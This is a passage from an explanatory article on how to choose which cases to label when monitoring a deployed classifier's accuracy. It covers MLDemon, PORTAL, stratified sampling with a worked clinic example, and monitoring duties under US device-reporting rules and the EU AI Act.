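The same reasoning shows how often to label. Estimating accuracy to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. If accuracy can change by at most Δ from one case to the next, the labels stay useful for about ε/Δ cases. Ignoring constants, the share of cases to label is therefore

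$$\frac{1/\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon/\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon^3}$$

Halving the permitted error multiplies the labelling work by eight. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) prove in *MLDEMON* that this rate is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no labelling policy can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

### Letting a monitor decide when to ask

A fixed schedule spends as many labels in quiet weeks as in eventful ones. MLDemon, the policy that Ginart and colleagues propose, uses a drift monitor to move labels towards the times when something seems to be happening:

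1. Compute an anomaly score from the inputs, usually by comparing the classifier's last 75 confidence values with the 75 before them.
2. Rank the score among all earlier scores.
3. Label more often when the score is unusually high and less often when it is low, within a minimum and a maximum rate.
4. Estimate current accuracy as the share of correct answers among the most recent labels, 15 in the experiments.

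The maximum rate keeps labeling within the budget. The minimum rate ensures that some labels are collected even when the anomaly score stays low, so that they can correct the monitor if it misses a change. If the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above some threshold, MLDemon also collects fewer labels while the estimated accuracy is far from that threshold.

The researchers compared MLDemon with a fixed schedule and with an earlier policy, request-and-reverify, which requests labels only after a drift alarm. They used eight data streams, including an email inbox, typing patterns, Australian weather and images of faces in which masks became more common. For each stream, they measured the trade-off between the number of labels and monitoring error in three ways. MLDemon had the best trade-off in 19 of the 24 comparisons. With few labels, its average error in estimating accuracy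 was about 20% lower than request-and-reverify's.

Where MLDemon was not the best, its published score was at most 22% worse than the best. Request-and-reverify was less predictable, and on one artificial stream its score was more than three times as bad as MLDemon's. According to the theory, this is because request-and-reverify requests no labels when accuracy falls without triggering the drift alarm, even if its detector is usually good. MLDemon avoids this failure, but if the anomaly score is useless, it has no real advantage over requesting labels on a fixed schedule.

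These results assume that experts answer immediately and are always right, so they do not apply directly to loans or illnesses that develop slowly. An estimate from 15 labels is also imprecise, with a standard error of nearly eight percentage points if true accuracy is 90%.

Later work supports adapting the labelling rate. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies classifiers that identify devices from their network traffic, with a labelling budget of 0.1% of that traffic. Cutting the labelling rate evenly made the updated classifier noticeably worse. Adjusting the rate to observed changes in the devices' behaviour used fewer labels and kept performance comparable to that of the full budget.

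### One budget for measuring and repairing

The operator may also need labels to decide how to respond to a change. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets a total labelling budget for a system that can retrain or return to an older model, and requires a waiting time between these interventions. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) uses labels to help adapt a model, and uses most of them early in the stream, when the model fits the new data worst. That timing suits repairing the model, but an operator who also wants to detect later changes must keep some labels in reserve.

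*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels to compare several possible interventions. Its controller, PORTAL, freezes every candidate's predictions before requesting a label, so each label can be used to score all of them. If two versions of a classifier agree on 900 of 1,000 inputs, only labels for the other 100 can show which is better. PORTAL therefore focuses its requests on inputs where the candidates disagree. It stops when the remaining labels cannot change the choice, or when the possible gain no longer justifies obtaining them.

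In one test, pictures arrived grouped by class, and an adjustment that usually helps reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. PORTAL reached 51.3%, so its labels helped mainly by preventing the harmful adjustment. On damaged pictures from another collection, PORTAL reached 79.3% with about 612 labels, while a comparable method needed 7,065 labels to reach 79.2%. Always applying the best fixed adjustment would have reached 79.7% without any labels, but an operator could not have known in advance which adjustment was best.

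Labelling badly chosen cases can be worse than labelling too few. Suppose a new version is two percentage points more accurate than the old one, but the selection of cases biases the comparison by five points towards the old one. The new version then measures three points worse on average, and more labels collected the same way make the operator more certain of the wrong choice.

### Checking the monitor as well

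Clinics often have labels for the cases a monitor flags, because a person reviews those anyway. A clinic can use these labels to count how many alarms are justified, but not to learn about the errors the monitor misses. To find those, the clinic must also label some of the cases the monitor accepts.

In an invented month, a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 cases and accepts 9,500. The clinic can afford 400 labels. If it spends them all on flagged cases and finds 160 errors, it learns that about 40% of the alarms are right. The monitor may be catching nearly every error or only a small share of them. The clinic therefore labels 100 flagged and 300 accepted cases, all drawn at random:

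| | Cases | Labels | Errors found | Estimated errors in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 190 |

The estimated total is 390 errors, an error rate of 3.9%. The monitor catches 200 of these, or 51%. Dividing the 46 errors found by the 400 labels would have given 11.5%, almost three times the estimated rate, because flagged cases make up a quarter of the sample but only a twentieth of all cases.

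The 51% is still uncertain. Six errors in 300 accepted cases are compatible with an error rate of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or between 70 and 410 missed errors. Even if the 40% were exact, the monitor could be catching between a third and three quarters of all errors. If the clinic had found no errors among the 300 cases, there could still be up to 95 missed errors by the rule of three.

The split sample also measures the overall error rate slightly more precisely, with a margin of 1.6 points compared with 1.9 for 400 labels drawn at random from all cases. Drawing from all cases in this way would take about 580 labels to reach the same precision. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) develops this idea further. The operator divides the cases into groups, samples likely errors more often within each group, and weights the results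 to correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate stays unbiased even if the guesses about likely errors are poor, although very poor guesses can cancel the gain in precision.

The weights are essential when the cases were chosen for another purpose. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests labelling the cases on which a model is most uncertain, to improve it and to notice deterioration sooner. An unweighted average over those cases would overstate the error rate. If the operator never labels a confident answer, they cannot use weighting to find out how often confident answers are wrong.

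### Monitoring duties in law

An organization with a legal duty to monitor its classifier still needs to choose a sample. In the United States, the reporting rule for medical devices (21 CFR Part 803) requires a manufacturer to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. For a screening classifier, these reports are selective labels, because a wrongly cleared patient appears in them only if somebody discovers the illness and connects it with the classifier.

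Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so incident reports alone are not enough. The data may come from the organisations that deploy the system or from other sources. The article does not mention missing labels or prescribe random audits, so the provider has to decide which cases to label and how many.
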